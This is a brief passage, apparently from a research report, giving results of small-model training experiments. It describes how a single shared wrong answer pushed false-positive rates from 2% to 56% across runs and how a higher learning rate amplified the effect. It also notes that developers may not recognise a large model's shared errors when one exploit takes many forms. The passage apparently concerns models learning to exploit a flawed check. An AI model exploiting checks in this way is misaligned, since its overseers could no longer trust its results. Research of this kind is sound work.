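The size of the effect depended heavily on the training settings. With a single shared wrong answer, the final share of false positives ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs, and tripling the learning rate raised the average increase in that share from 3 to 60 percentage points. Experiments on a model this small also can't establish how easily a developer would recognise a large model's shared errors, where the same exploit can take many forms.
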